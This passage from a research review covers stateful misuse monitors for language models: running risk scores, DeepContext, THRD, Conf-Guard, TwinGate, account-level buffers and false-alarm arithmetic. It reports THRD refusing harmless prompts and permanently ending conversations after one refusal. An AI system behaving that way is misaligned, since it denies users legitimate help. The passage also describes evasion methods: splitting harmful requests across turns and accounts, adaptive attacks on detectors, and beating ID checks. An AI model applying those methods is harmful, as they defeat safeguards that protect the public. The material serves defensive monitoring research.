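| Learned state (6,144 numbers) | 20,000 | About 12 KB |
| Running score | 20,000 | One number |

With a million such conversations open at once, the learned states would take about 12 gigabytes and the caches about 2.6 million gigabytes. The provider could delete the caches of idle conversations and reread the text if the user returned. Anthropic's probe needs no cache of its own.

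### How long a score should remember

A simple running score is

*S*(*t*) = 0.9 × *S*(*t* − 1) + *r*(*t*),

where *r*(*t*) is the risk of turn *t* by itself. The score starts from zero, and the alarm goes off at 0.6. The monitor keeps 90% of the old score at each turn, so a risky turn loses about half its weight after seven turns.

Suppose each message in a harmful conversation scores 0.1. A stateless filter with an alarm threshold of 0.6 would never flag any of them. The running score goes 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and so on, reaching 0.57 at turn 8 and triggering the alarm at turn 9 with 0.61.

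Suppose a nurse preparing a class on overdoses asks questions that add 0.07 per turn. Her score climbs more slowly but reaches 0.605 at turn 19, so the monitor flags her too.

With a steady risk of *r* per turn, this score approaches 10 × *r* and never passes it. The nurse's limit is 0.7, which is above the alarm. An ordinary conversation at 0.02 per turn has a limit of 0.2, so it never sets off the alarm. Changing how much of the old score the monitor keeps moves these limits:

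| Share of old score kept | Harmful (0.1 per turn) | Nurse (0.07) | Ordinary (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Never | Never | Never |
| 90% | Turn 9 | Turn 19 | Never |
| 95% | Turn 7 | Turn 11 | Never |
| 100% | Turn 6 | Turn 9 | Turn 30 |

Carrying over 95% of the risk score each turn instead of 90% catches the harmful conversation two turns sooner but flags the nurse eight turns sooner. A monitor that carries over the whole score will flag anyone who talks for long enough.

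The operator could instead keep the 90% and raise the alarm threshold to 0.8. The nurse would not set off the alarm, but the harmful conversation would continue until turn 16. Forgetting also has the same drawback as a network detector's timeout, because risk from early turns can fade before the later parts of a request arrive.

Averaging the risk of all the turns doesn't avoid the problem. If one turn scores 0.8 and the next 39 are harmless and score 0, the average is 0.02, the same as for 40 ordinary turns that each score 0.02. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), which proposes a monitor with several separate checks, cites an analysis showing that such averages are inherently insufficient.

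### Letting training decide what to keep

The 90% in the toy score is a guess, and it applies equally to every subject. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, use a network that learns what to keep. A small language model turns each user message into a list of numbers, and a recurrent network uses them to update its state:

*h*(*t*) = (1 − *z*) × *h*(*t* − 1) + *z* × *c*(*t*).

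Here *h* is the state, and *c*(*t*) is a proposed new state based on the latest message and the old state. If *z* is 0.1, the network keeps 90% of the old value, as in the toy score. But it calculates a new *z* at every turn for each number in the state, so it can keep a suspicious detail and drop small talk. The final classifier reads both the state and the latest message, so it can catch a blatant request at the first turn.

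Albrethsen and colleagues report their results as *F1*, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*).

In a test on 210 harmful multi-turn conversations and 800 harmless ones, DeepContext had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.83, for an F1 score of 0.84. A perfect monitor has an F1 of 1, and a monitor with low precision or low recall has a low F1. Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian 3.3 tied for the best F1 among the nine other systems, at 0.67. Amazon's filter scored 0.38 and Microsoft's 0.19.

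F1 depends partly on precision, which depends on how common harmful conversations are. A monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.88 if half the conversations are harmful, but only 0.14 if one in a thousand is. DeepContext's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 28 of the 800 harmless conversations, or 3.5%. At that rate, if one conversation in a thousand were harmful, it would flag about 42 harmless conversations for every harmful one it caught.

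DeepContext took 19 milliseconds per turn, while Llama Guard 4, a much larger classifier from Meta, took 43. The comparison with Granite Guardian is less clear because the paper gives that system's time as 125 milliseconds in one place and 1,430 in another.

All four authors work for Highflame, a company that is building a wider security system around DeepContext. The test also favored their monitor, because they had trained it on other conversations from three of the ten test sources. The harmful conversations were longer too, with a median of seven turns against four for the harmless ones, so a monitor could do fairly well just by raising its risk score as a conversation went on.

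One of Albrethsen and colleagues' side experiments is more useful for choosing a design. They gave four language models either the full conversation or only the last five turns, and none did better with the full conversation. Llama Guard 4's F1 fell from 0.51 with the last five turns to 0.42 with the full conversation. They think harmless early turns dilute the signs of an attack.

### Summarizing each message

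*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that keeps a summary of each message instead of a single state for the conversation. One network summarizes each message separately. A smaller network compares the summaries, which can reveal that a user has returned to a subject the model refused earlier. The smaller network can also look back at individual words.

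The detector reads at most the latest 24 messages, or about twelve turns, and cuts each to 256 tokens, for a maximum of 6,144 tokens. Comparing every token with every other would require about 38 million comparisons in each layer of a network, while comparing tokens only within each message requires about 1.6 million. Hu and colleagues base their claim that the detector is efficient on counts like these and give no timings. Because of these limits, the detector would read less than a third of the text in the 40-turn example and nothing from the first 28 turns.

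On 14,038 conversations, it had an F1 of 0.94, with a recall of 92.1% and a false-positive rate of 2.8%. The runner-up was Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model that Hu and colleagues asked to judge the same conversations. It had an F1 of 0.87, a recall of 78.3% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. When they replaced the part that compares summaries with a plain average, recall fell to 75.6% and false positives rose to 4.6%, so the comparison between messages helped.

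Hu and colleagues work for Zscaler, which sells network security. Their test set is much larger than DeepContext's, and it includes long harmless conversations so that a detector can't identify the harmful ones by length alone. But a language model generated about 55% of the harmful conversations, and the training data contains many generated attacks of the same kinds. Hu and colleagues removed conversations that shared text with the training set, but this doesn't remove a shared style, which their detector could have learned and Claude could not.

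### Scores written by hand

Mishra and colleagues, who defined the conversations that only a stateful filter could catch, also built a running score. It adds up three signals:

- how far the conversation has drifted from its opening subject (weight 0.35),
- how much sensitive information the model has given out about particular people, organizations and places (0.45), and
- how quickly the model's refusals are declining (0.20).

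The risk score did badly on 240 eight-turn test conversations. Its AUC was 0.60, barely above guessing. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of the harmful conversations, it also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones.

The overall figure combines very different results. The AUC was 0.985 or higher for two of the three kinds of harm in the test, but only 0.16, far worse than guessing, for the third, in which the user collects facts about a person. The harmless versions of those conversations were about people such as Marie Curie, and they named more people and places than the harmful versions did. A hand-written score is easy to explain, but it goes wrong when harmless conversations contain more of what it counts than harmful ones do.

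A small network trained on the same signals and a few others did far better, with an AUC of 0.993 and a false-positive rate of 0.8%. But GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose model, reached an AUC of 1 by reading the complete conversations. The test was easy for any model that could read the text, so a high score on it doesn't mean much.

The signals were also slow to compute, even though the score is only one number. They took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation and 1.7 seconds per turn in a 128-turn conversation, because the program recalculated them from the beginning each time.

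Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, combine a score with rereading. At each turn, a language model rates the new message from 1 to 5, and a second check reads the history for signs of escalation. A third check sometimes examines the model's reply for material that could help with later harm, and its verdict counts at the next turn. If *R* is the rating and *H* is the contribution from the other two checks, the score is

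*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × *H*.

The history therefore matters most when the latest message looks harmless. Suppose *H* is 2. A message rated 1 gets a score of 1 + 1 × 2 = 3, and one rated 3 gets 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. The model answers with extra safety instructions if the score is above 2.0 and refuses if it is above 3.5. A score that keeps rising for three turns gets a further penalty. After one refusal, the system refuses everything else in the conversation.

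Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small open models against two automated multi-turn attack programs. The attacks succeeded 73% to 100% of the time without a defense and 0.2% to 4.0% of the time with THRD. In a separate test, removing the check on the history raised the success rate from 1.6% to 26.1%, which is good evidence that checking the history helped block attacks.

THRD is slow, though, adding about 15 seconds per turn on one model and 22 on the other with a single consumer graphics card. Most of that time went to rereading the conversation history. It also refused 12.4% and 18.8% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, about three percentage points more than the models refused without it.

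Those prompts were single messages, so the test couldn't measure how often THRD would cut off a long harmless conversation. Because its refusal is permanent, if each turn independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, THRD would cut off about a third of harmless 40-turn conversations. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too conservative for general use.

### A threshold with a guarantee

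All these monitors need a threshold. Mishra and colleagues and Hu and colleagues chose theirs using labeled conversations kept separate from the test set. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) shows how to choose a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. The paper is from Layer 6 AI, a lab owned by the Canadian bank TD.

The provider collects harmful conversations and marks the point in each where the model gives an unsafe reply. It then picks the least strict threshold that would have stopped enough of them before that point. To stop at least a share *γ* of future attacks, the threshold must stop at least (*n* + 1) × *γ* of the *n* collected ones. With 99 collected attacks and a target of 95%, that means 100 × 0.95 = 95 of them.

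The guarantee follows from ranking the 99 old attacks and one new one from the easiest to stop to the hardest. If the new attack comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The threshold stops any attack in the first 95, so it stops the new attack with a probability of at least 95%.

This is true for any score, even a useless one, because the guarantee doesn't cover false alarms. A monitor could satisfy it by stopping every conversation before the first reply. When the collection of attacks is too small for the target, the monitor has to do this. With 15 attacks and a target of 95%, the threshold would have to stop at least 16 × 0.95 = 15.2 attacks, which is more than the collection contains, so the monitor must stop everything.

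The harder condition is that new attacks must resemble the old ones. Formally, the conversations must be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change the probabilities, though the turns within a conversation can depend on each other in any way. The guarantee no longer applies if people invent a new method after the provider has set the threshold. When Zhang and colleagues tested attack strategies missing from the collected set, the promised rate held in most cases but not all.

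With the threshold set to stop 5% of harmless conversations, the method let through between 3.4% and 12.5% of attacks when one language model attacked another. When people wrote the attack prompts and the harmless examples were real conversations, it let through 19.8% in one test and 47.2% in another, where the model had instructions to be more compliant. This gap is a good reason to give less weight to results from attacks generated by language models.

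Conf-Guard is grouped with these systems, but most of its scores are based only on the latest turn, and the monitor stops the conversation the first time a score crosses the threshold. Results for the scores that also use earlier turns again raise doubts about whether rereading them helps. Zhang and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 with and without the earlier turns, and in five of six tests of the model's replies, it missed more attacks when given the earlier turns.

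### Deciding when and how to step in

*Cognitive Firewall* describes TurnGate, a monitor that reads the history along with the reply the model is about to send, and blocks at the earliest turn where the reply would enable harm. In the guessing game with the four-digit number, it would block the reply that leaves few enough candidates for the player to try them all. Blocking at the first digit would annoy players who were no threat, while waiting until the last would be too late because the player could already have tried the remaining candidates.

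TurnGate can still only send the reply or block it. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, trained a monitor called TrajSafe with more options. At each turn, it can do nothing or give the model an instruction, such as to ask what the user wants the information for, leave out some details, steer toward a safer goal, or refuse. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a similar system, which looks for cues in the history up to each turn and then selects an action.

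Guo and colleagues trained TrajSafe by trial and error on simulated conversations. TrajSafe tried several interventions at the same point in a conversation, and the training program compared the outcomes. Half of the reward was for a harmless outcome and half for restraint. With a malicious user, TrajSafe got the full restraint score if it intervened once or twice, and a lower score for each further intervention. With a harmless user, it got the full score only if it stayed silent, and a single intervention in a four-turn conversation cut the score from 1 to 0.225.

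In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, the TrajSafe monitor reduced the share of malicious conversations that produced something harmful from 86.4% to 9.9%. It raised the share of harmless conversations with an unnecessary refusal from 8.9% to 11.6%. With GPT-oss-safeguard, the strongest competing classifier, those shares were 29.6% and 55.5%. TrajSafe increased the time per turn by 34%, from 9.6 to 12.9 seconds, while GPT-oss-safeguard increased it by 90%.

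These figures are a good argument for milder options than refusal, since after a false alarm the nurse only has to answer one extra question instead of losing the conversation. The evidence is still fairly thin, because the test had 132 malicious and 146 harmless scenarios, and a language model played every user from a written plan. Guo and colleagues work at Georgia Tech and received a gift from Google for the research.

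### Test conversations that give the answer away

A monitor can score well on a test without detecting harm if the harmful conversations differ from the harmless ones in some other way. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme case in CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 conversations. In their version, every harmful conversation has three user turns and every harmless conversation has only one, so a program that only counts turns gets an AUC of 1.

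Any running score that tends to rise as a conversation goes on would also do well on CoSafe. Mishra and colleagues therefore made all their own test conversations eight turns long, so that counting turns works no better than guessing.

To test their network on text by real people, Mishra and colleagues took 750 harmful conversations from CoSafe and 222 harmless ones from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users shared online. The network's AUC was about 0.92. Every conversation had three user turns, so the network couldn't use the number of turns to separate harmful from harmless. But the two groups came from different collections, and the network may partly have learned to tell the collections apart.

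The choice of harmless conversations can matter even more than the choice of harmful ones. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) studied GradSafe, a detector whose developers had tested it on single prompts. GradSafe computes the model's *gradient* for a reply that begins with "Sure", which is a list of how much each of the model's internal settings would have to change to make that reply more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe scores a new prompt by how closely its gradient matches theirs.

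To apply this to conversations, Sheta and colleagues scored the user's messages in groups of up to three consecutive messages and kept the highest score. They tested the detector on 537 harmful conversations written by people. Its AUC was 0.98 for distinguishing these from 183 harmless conversations generated by a language model, and 0.76 for distinguishing them from 2,000 real harmless conversations from WildChat, matched for length.

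The threshold carried over to real conversations even less well than the AUC. A threshold that suited the generated conversations flagged 8.7% of them but 90.9% of the real ones. The generated conversations were short, polite and about subjects like cooking, while real users argue, role-play and ask about sensitive subjects.

This detector also did worse with more context. Its AUC fell from 0.81 when it scored each user message alone to 0.76 with groups of three and 0.74 with all the user's messages together. On a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, using all the messages worked slightly better than using fewer, but every version was close to chance. The detector also failed on automated escalation attacks, ranking most of the successful ones below ordinary conversations when it scored messages in groups of three.

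Part of the reason may be that GradSafe never reads the model's replies, where the harmful material in these attacks usually appears. Its results therefore don't count against exchange classifiers, which do read the replies. Together with the results for Llama Guard, they suggest that a classifier built for short texts will not necessarily improve when given longer ones. The monitors that benefited from history, such as DeepContext and THRD, had a part designed to use it.

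The tests also provide little evidence about how well the monitor handles people who change tactics to beat it. Albrethsen and colleagues and Hu and colleagues scored finished conversations, in which nobody could react to an alarm. The attack programs that Ma and colleagues used do adapt to the model's replies, but they weren't designed to beat THRD, and Ma and colleagues warn that attacks designed to do so might do better. Anthropic's bounty program, which paid people to beat the classifiers, was a harder test in this respect.

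Even a monitor that passed such a test would start from zero when the user opened a new conversation, unless the provider linked its score to the account.

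## Misuse spread over separate conversations and accounts

An account monitor carries evidence from one conversation to the next, so it can connect parts of a request that arrive in separate sessions. But it can't keep everything and reread it each time. A user who sends 20 messages a day, at 200 tokens each, writes about 1.5 million tokens a year, far more than a small classifier can read at once. The designer therefore has to choose which messages to keep, how to judge them together, and what to do with an account that looks harmful. The last choice matters more than it does for a message filter, because a user can lose the whole account, instead of one reply, to a false alarm.

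### Questions worth splitting

Brown and colleagues built a test set for such monitors, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. It contains only questions that weak models get wrong, that safety-trained models refuse, and that strong models can answer when they don't refuse. Nobody needs to split up a question that a free model without safeguards can answer, or that a better model will answer when asked directly.

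The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, into more dangerous ones. They dropped questions whose answers strong models disagreed on, which left 4,042 of 4,800 candidates. They then removed those that Claude would answer, leaving 1,227, and those that weak models could answer, leaving 50 biology questions, about 1% of the original pool. (An appendix lists batches totaling 7,500 candidates, so the true share may be lower.) The answers marked as correct are the ones the strong models agreed on, so a few of the 50 may be wrong.

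Splitting the questions instead of asking them directly raised the share answered correctly from 3% to as much as 46% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 1% to as much as 51% with GPT-5. Some of the increase is luck, since guessing on multiple-choice questions produces some correct answers.

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a message filter could pick out the parts of these questions. For comparison, they split ordinary WMDP questions, which models almost never refuse, in the same way. The filter therefore couldn't succeed just by noticing that a message was part of something larger. These are the AUCs for Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B:

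| | Ordinary jailbreaks | Parts of split requests |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| After training on such attacks | 0.89 | 0.76 |

As released, the filter did little better than guessing on the parts. Training helped, but the conditions favored the defender because the same program wrote both the training and test examples. It's also doubtful that any message filter could score close to 1 here, because every part of a harmful question counts as harmful, and some of those parts may be harmless.

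### The latest messages or the worst ones

The simpler of Brown and colleagues' two account monitors is a *rolling window*, in which a classifier reads the user's most recent messages (fewer than 100), regardless of which conversations they came from.

The other is a *buffer* of each user's most suspicious messages. The trained Llama Guard scores every message by itself, and the monitor keeps the 30 with the highest scores from the user's whole history. When a new message arrives, a classifier reads the buffer, starting with the highest-scoring message, and labels the user harmful or harmless. If the label is harmful, the monitor refuses everything the user sends from then on.

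Suppose a user's messages score 2, 7, 1, 6, 2, 1, 8 and 1, and the monitor has room for three. The window holds the last three, which score 1, 8 and 1. The buffer holds the three highest-scoring messages, the 7, 6 and 8, and keeps them until higher-scoring messages replace them, even if that takes months.

The buffer raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a general-purpose model almost nine times as large. The larger model probably gained more because working out what 30 messages have in common takes more reasoning than scoring one.

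Brown and colleagues call the buffer relatively inexpensive. At 200 tokens per message, it holds about 6,000 tokens per user, or about 24 kilobytes of text. Reading the buffer takes more resources than storing it, since the classifier reads about thirty times as much text as a filter that checks only the new message. Prompt caching could avoid much of this extra work as long as the buffer stays the same.

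Large numbers of harmless messages weaken both designs. They push older messages out of a window, and some take up places in a buffer because the filter scored them too high. The buffer performed better in the tests, but false alarms still rose for every classifier. This affects honest users too, because anyone who uses a model all day builds up a long history that includes some odd-looking questions.

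The buffer also depends on the filter it was supposed to improve on. If part of a harmful request looks completely innocent, it gets a low score and never enters the buffer, so the second classifier can't connect it to anything. The users in these tests were random draws of 10 to 400 messages from the two sets of questions, whereas real people's histories also include things like recipes and tax questions. Sheta and colleagues' detector did much worse on real conversations than on generated ones, and an account monitor might too.

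### Requests with no account attached

A buffer for each user doesn't help if the provider can't tell which requests come from the same user. *TwinGate* assumes the worst case, where everyone's requests arrive in a single stream without names, addresses or session labels. It tries to link the parts of a harmful request by meaning alone.

An ordinary search for similar texts groups requests by subject, so TwinGate trains an *encoder*, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, to give similar lists to requests with the same harmful purpose. Training makes the lists for the parts of one harmful goal more like each other and more like the list for the complete request they came from, and less like the lists for harmless requests. It doesn't make the lists for harmless requests more like each other. When the developers tried a version that did, detection became far worse.

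A second encoder, without this training, compares the plain meaning of requests. For each new request, the system does the following:

1. It looks for an earlier request that means almost the same thing. If there is one, it repeats the decision it made then.
2. Otherwise, it looks for the earlier request with the most similar purpose, and blocks the new one if the two are similar enough.
3. It stores both lists of numbers and the decision.

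Thousands of people ask the same harmless questions, and the first step keeps their requests from matching each other in the second step. The first step also means that if the system wrongly blocks one student's question, it will block the next student who asks the same thing.

The first part of a harmful request normally gets through, since there is nothing for it to match. The developers also tried waiting for more than one match before blocking, with the false-positive rate held below 0.2%:

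| Matches required | Harmful goals caught | First part blocked, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

Waiting makes the results worse on both counts. With one match, the users it catches get between one and two answers first.

These figures are impressive for a system that has no information about who is asking, but they slightly overstate its performance. A harmful goal counts as caught if the system blocks any of its parts, while the false-positive rate is for single requests. At 0.2% per request, someone who sends 100 harmless requests has about an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors are independent. The goals in the test were new to the system, but they came from the same four public collections as its training goals, so many may have been similar to those.

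The system is fast because its encoders are small. It processed more than 1,700 requests per second on four graphics cards, compared with about 200 for the larger classifiers. Memory is a tighter limit, since one card holds about 6 million stored requests, or 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests per second.

To save space, the system merges similar old entries and drops those that have gone longest without a match. Detection held up when the store could hold only a quarter of the traffic, but got noticeably worse at 15%. If the one-quarter figure also held for a service with 1,000 requests per second, remembering one day would take about 22 million entries, or four cards per encoder, and remembering a week would take about 25 cards per encoder. The developers say that keeping such records forever would also violate privacy principles.

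Sun and colleagues' proof implies that TwinGate can't distinguish one person asking two questions from two strangers who each ask one on the same day. TwinGate blocks the request but takes no action against the user, which is reasonable because someone else may have asked the other question.

### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers defending image classifiers had already tried both per-account memory and memory shared across accounts. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed keeping each account's recent images and closing accounts that sent many near-copies, a sign that someone was searching for a tiny change that would fool the classifier. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) adapted the attacks to four such defenses, two of which shared one memory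 across all accounts. The adapted attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against all four defenses, up from close to 0% against the strongest one.

TwinGate's developers tested it against attackers who knew how it worked. An automated attack program succeeded about 99% of the time without the defense, 9% with it, and at most 18% after the developers adapted the attack. The success rates with the defense were low partly because the program's failed attempts stayed in the store, which made its later attempts easier to recognize. But some of the image defenses had also passed their own developers' tests against adapted attacks before Feng and colleagues beat them, so the 18% is best treated as provisional.

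### What Anthropic has caught

Most evidence about real users comes from companies' reports on accounts they have banned. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads for the company's investigators: detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public information. The investigators review what a user was doing and try to identify them. After banning the user's accounts, they use what they learned to improve the classifiers.

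In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through a combination of automated safeguards and investigations, but the study doesn't give the number found by each. The company summarized each account's activity, matched it to a public catalogue of attack techniques, and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100.

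The score adds three factors: how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed, and how much damage resulted or could have. Security teams often multiply such factors instead, but multiplying would give a score of zero to a person who had built working malware and had no known victim yet. Investigators want to find that person early.

A simple count of suspicious activity would have been a poor guide to risk. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its risk score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A group that ran an espionage campaign got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. It stood out because it had an AI agent link the stages of an attack together with little human help. Brown and colleagues point to the same campaign as evidence that account bans can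 work against split requests. The group had divided its intrusions into requests that each looked plausible alone, and Anthropic stopped it partly by banning the accounts, though the company didn't disclose how the requests were spread among them.

The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. They also chose the 832 accounts from a larger group of banned accounts because their records were detailed enough to classify, so the sample leans toward misuse that is easy to document.

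Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, has better examples of harm that no single conversation contains. In one case, someone used Claude to buy goods for Russian government and defense customers. Anthropic calls the requests, which were for price quotes, tender documents and supplier lists, "individually mundane". The person's briefings to a director made the purpose clear by describing the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

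In another case, a company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 real ones in two weeks. The instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and neither the deception nor the money-making was visible in any exchange, so even a monitor that read every conversation in full would have found little evidence of misuse. The accounts were more suspicious, since most were connected to proxy networks, which relay other people's traffic and hide its origin. Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts.

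Message-level filters can still help uncover misuse spread over many accounts. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering a virus. Investigators followed up and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In another case, the first lead was a tip from an outside research group, which suggests that Anthropic's own monitors had missed the activity or not yet acted on it.

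Anthropic says it selected these cases for being notable and new, not typical. Nobody can calculate recall from them or from the 832 accounts, because undetected cases can't be counted.

### When an account isn't one person

Account monitors work best when each account belongs to one person. One account in the September report was a relay that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A buffer of that account's most suspicious questions would have mixed questions from different customers.

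The opposite problem is one organization using thousands of accounts. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers to train its own models, and switched to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to try to trace such accounts to the organization behind them, so that it can act against all of them together.

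That is encouraging for defenders, but the operation's scale made it easier to detect. At its peak, it sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Someone who spreads a dozen questions across a few accounts leaves much less evidence.

Resellers make the problem common. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) describes brokers who sell access to users in China, where Claude is officially blocked. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants are in this business. Most of the customers may only want help with their code, but their messages reach the provider under someone else's account.

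Providers have responded with identity checks. Anthropic asks some users for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to its page *Identity verification on Claude*. In June 2026, a spokesperson said that a new policy on ID documents applied only to a small group of users whose accounts had been flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). By September, Anthropic said that signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country could trigger a check, and that it banned accounts that failed. OpenAI requires ID from organizations that build on its models and lets each document verify only one organization in 90 days, according to *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu.

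Brown and colleagues recommend this kind of friction because each extra account then takes time and money, and switching between accounts can itself look unusual. The price depends on the market. Antipov (2026) reports in *Российский IT спасают мигранты со строек. Без них Claude не открывается* that intermediaries in Russia charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles to get an account through Claude's check, using migrant workers from Central Asia as stand-ins. The provider then has a genuine document for the account, but the document belongs to someone who never uses the account.

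Checks also affect people who have done nothing harmful. In Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), users complain that Anthropic blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia, so such bans may enforce a location rule rather than respond to what the users asked.

Attackers can get around identity checks altogether with stolen API keys, the secret codes that a customer's software sends with each request to show which account it belongs to. Anthropic says that a thief can sell a stolen key, use it for computing at someone else's expense, and hide their identity, because the activity appears under the owner's name. One hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, and blended the traffic with that of the real owners.

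A stolen key may belong to a well-known company that passed every check. The company's harmless requests then dilute the thief's, and this kind of dilution weakened both of Brown and colleagues' monitors. If the provider blocks the account, it also cuts off the company. Anthropic advises customers to guard these keys as carefully as the passwords to their live systems.

### Other companies' models, and models with no company

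After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the covert science platform, the operator returned within days. The platform's developers also changed it so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. The dating apps also used several companies' models, each for a different job. Each provider has records of only its own part, so an account monitor at one company can't combine its records with those of another. In both cases, Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies only after it had investigated.

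*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, leave no records with any provider. If someone uses one to plan a task or combine the answers, no provider can observe that part of the work. Brown and colleagues cite an estimate that these models have trailed the best commercial ones by at least six months, and note that the gap is closing. As it closes, fewer capabilities are available only from monitored models.

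They argue that commercial services would still be worth defending if the gap disappeared, because a company can run the same model much faster. In their example, one ordinary processor produces about one token per second, while the company's hardware produces 100. That speed could be reason enough to use the monitored service for long tasks that an AI agent works through in many steps.

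## False alarms and badly timed alarms

Every monitor flags some people who have done nothing wrong, and they can face anything from one extra question to a closed account. When harmful conversations are rare, these false alarms can far outnumber the true ones. Network defenders studied this problem in the late 1990s.

### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that false alarms limit an intrusion detector more than missed attacks do. His argument starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If 10,000 people take the test, about one sick person and 100 healthy people test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Most people guess a much higher figure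 because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the *base-rate fallacy*.

Axelsson applied this to a small office with a couple of dozen users and one security officer. He assumed that its computers logged 100,000 events a day and that two of these were intrusions. If a detector catches both but also flags one harmless event in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, it can flag only one harmless event in 100,000.

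The officer might have time to check 100 alarms a day, but Axelsson expected people to stop checking when nearly all of them were false. He based this on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, not on experiments in intrusion detection. Those studies suggested that most people have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. He also compared published tests of detectors with his target false-alarm rate. Detectors that looked for unusual behavior had rates at least ten times too high, while some that looked for known attacks came close to the target.

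The same calculation works for conversations. If a share *p* of conversations is harmful, and a monitor has recall *R* and false-positive rate *F*, then

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor's recall is 95%. Out of a million conversations, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 95 of them. The number of false alarms depends on the false-positive rate:

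| False-positive rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

Anthropic's probe-based classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries in a live trial, so the third row is realistic for a very good system. Even in that row, about five alarms in six are false. Catching all 100 harmful conversations would raise precision only from 16% to 17%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 28%. The assumed rate of one harmful conversation in 10,000 is a guess. If the true rate were one in 100,000, precision in that row would be about 2%.

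Low precision matters less in the first stage of a cascade, which can flag 10% of traffic for a better classifier to check. But if a provider banned users based on that first alarm alone, about 999 in every 1,000 bans would be mistaken.

### How false alarms add up over a conversation

The table assumes one verdict per conversation, but many monitors give a verdict at every turn, so a long conversation has many chances to set off a false alarm. If the false-positive rate is *f* per turn and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* turns is

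1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless turns, and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags a harmless 50-turn conversation at least once is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, only about 0.2% of flagged conversations are harmful. To reduce the false alarm rate for 50-turn conversations to 0.05%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one turn in 100,000, the same rate Axelsson wanted for his office.

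Real turns aren't independent. A monitor that rereads the history at turn 31 processes mostly the same text as at turn 30, so it will usually reach the same verdict. If the verdict never changed during a conversation, the false alarm rate for the whole conversation would stay at 0.1%. The rate can't exceed 50 × 0.1% = 5% no matter how the turns depend on each other, so the independent case is close to the worst case.

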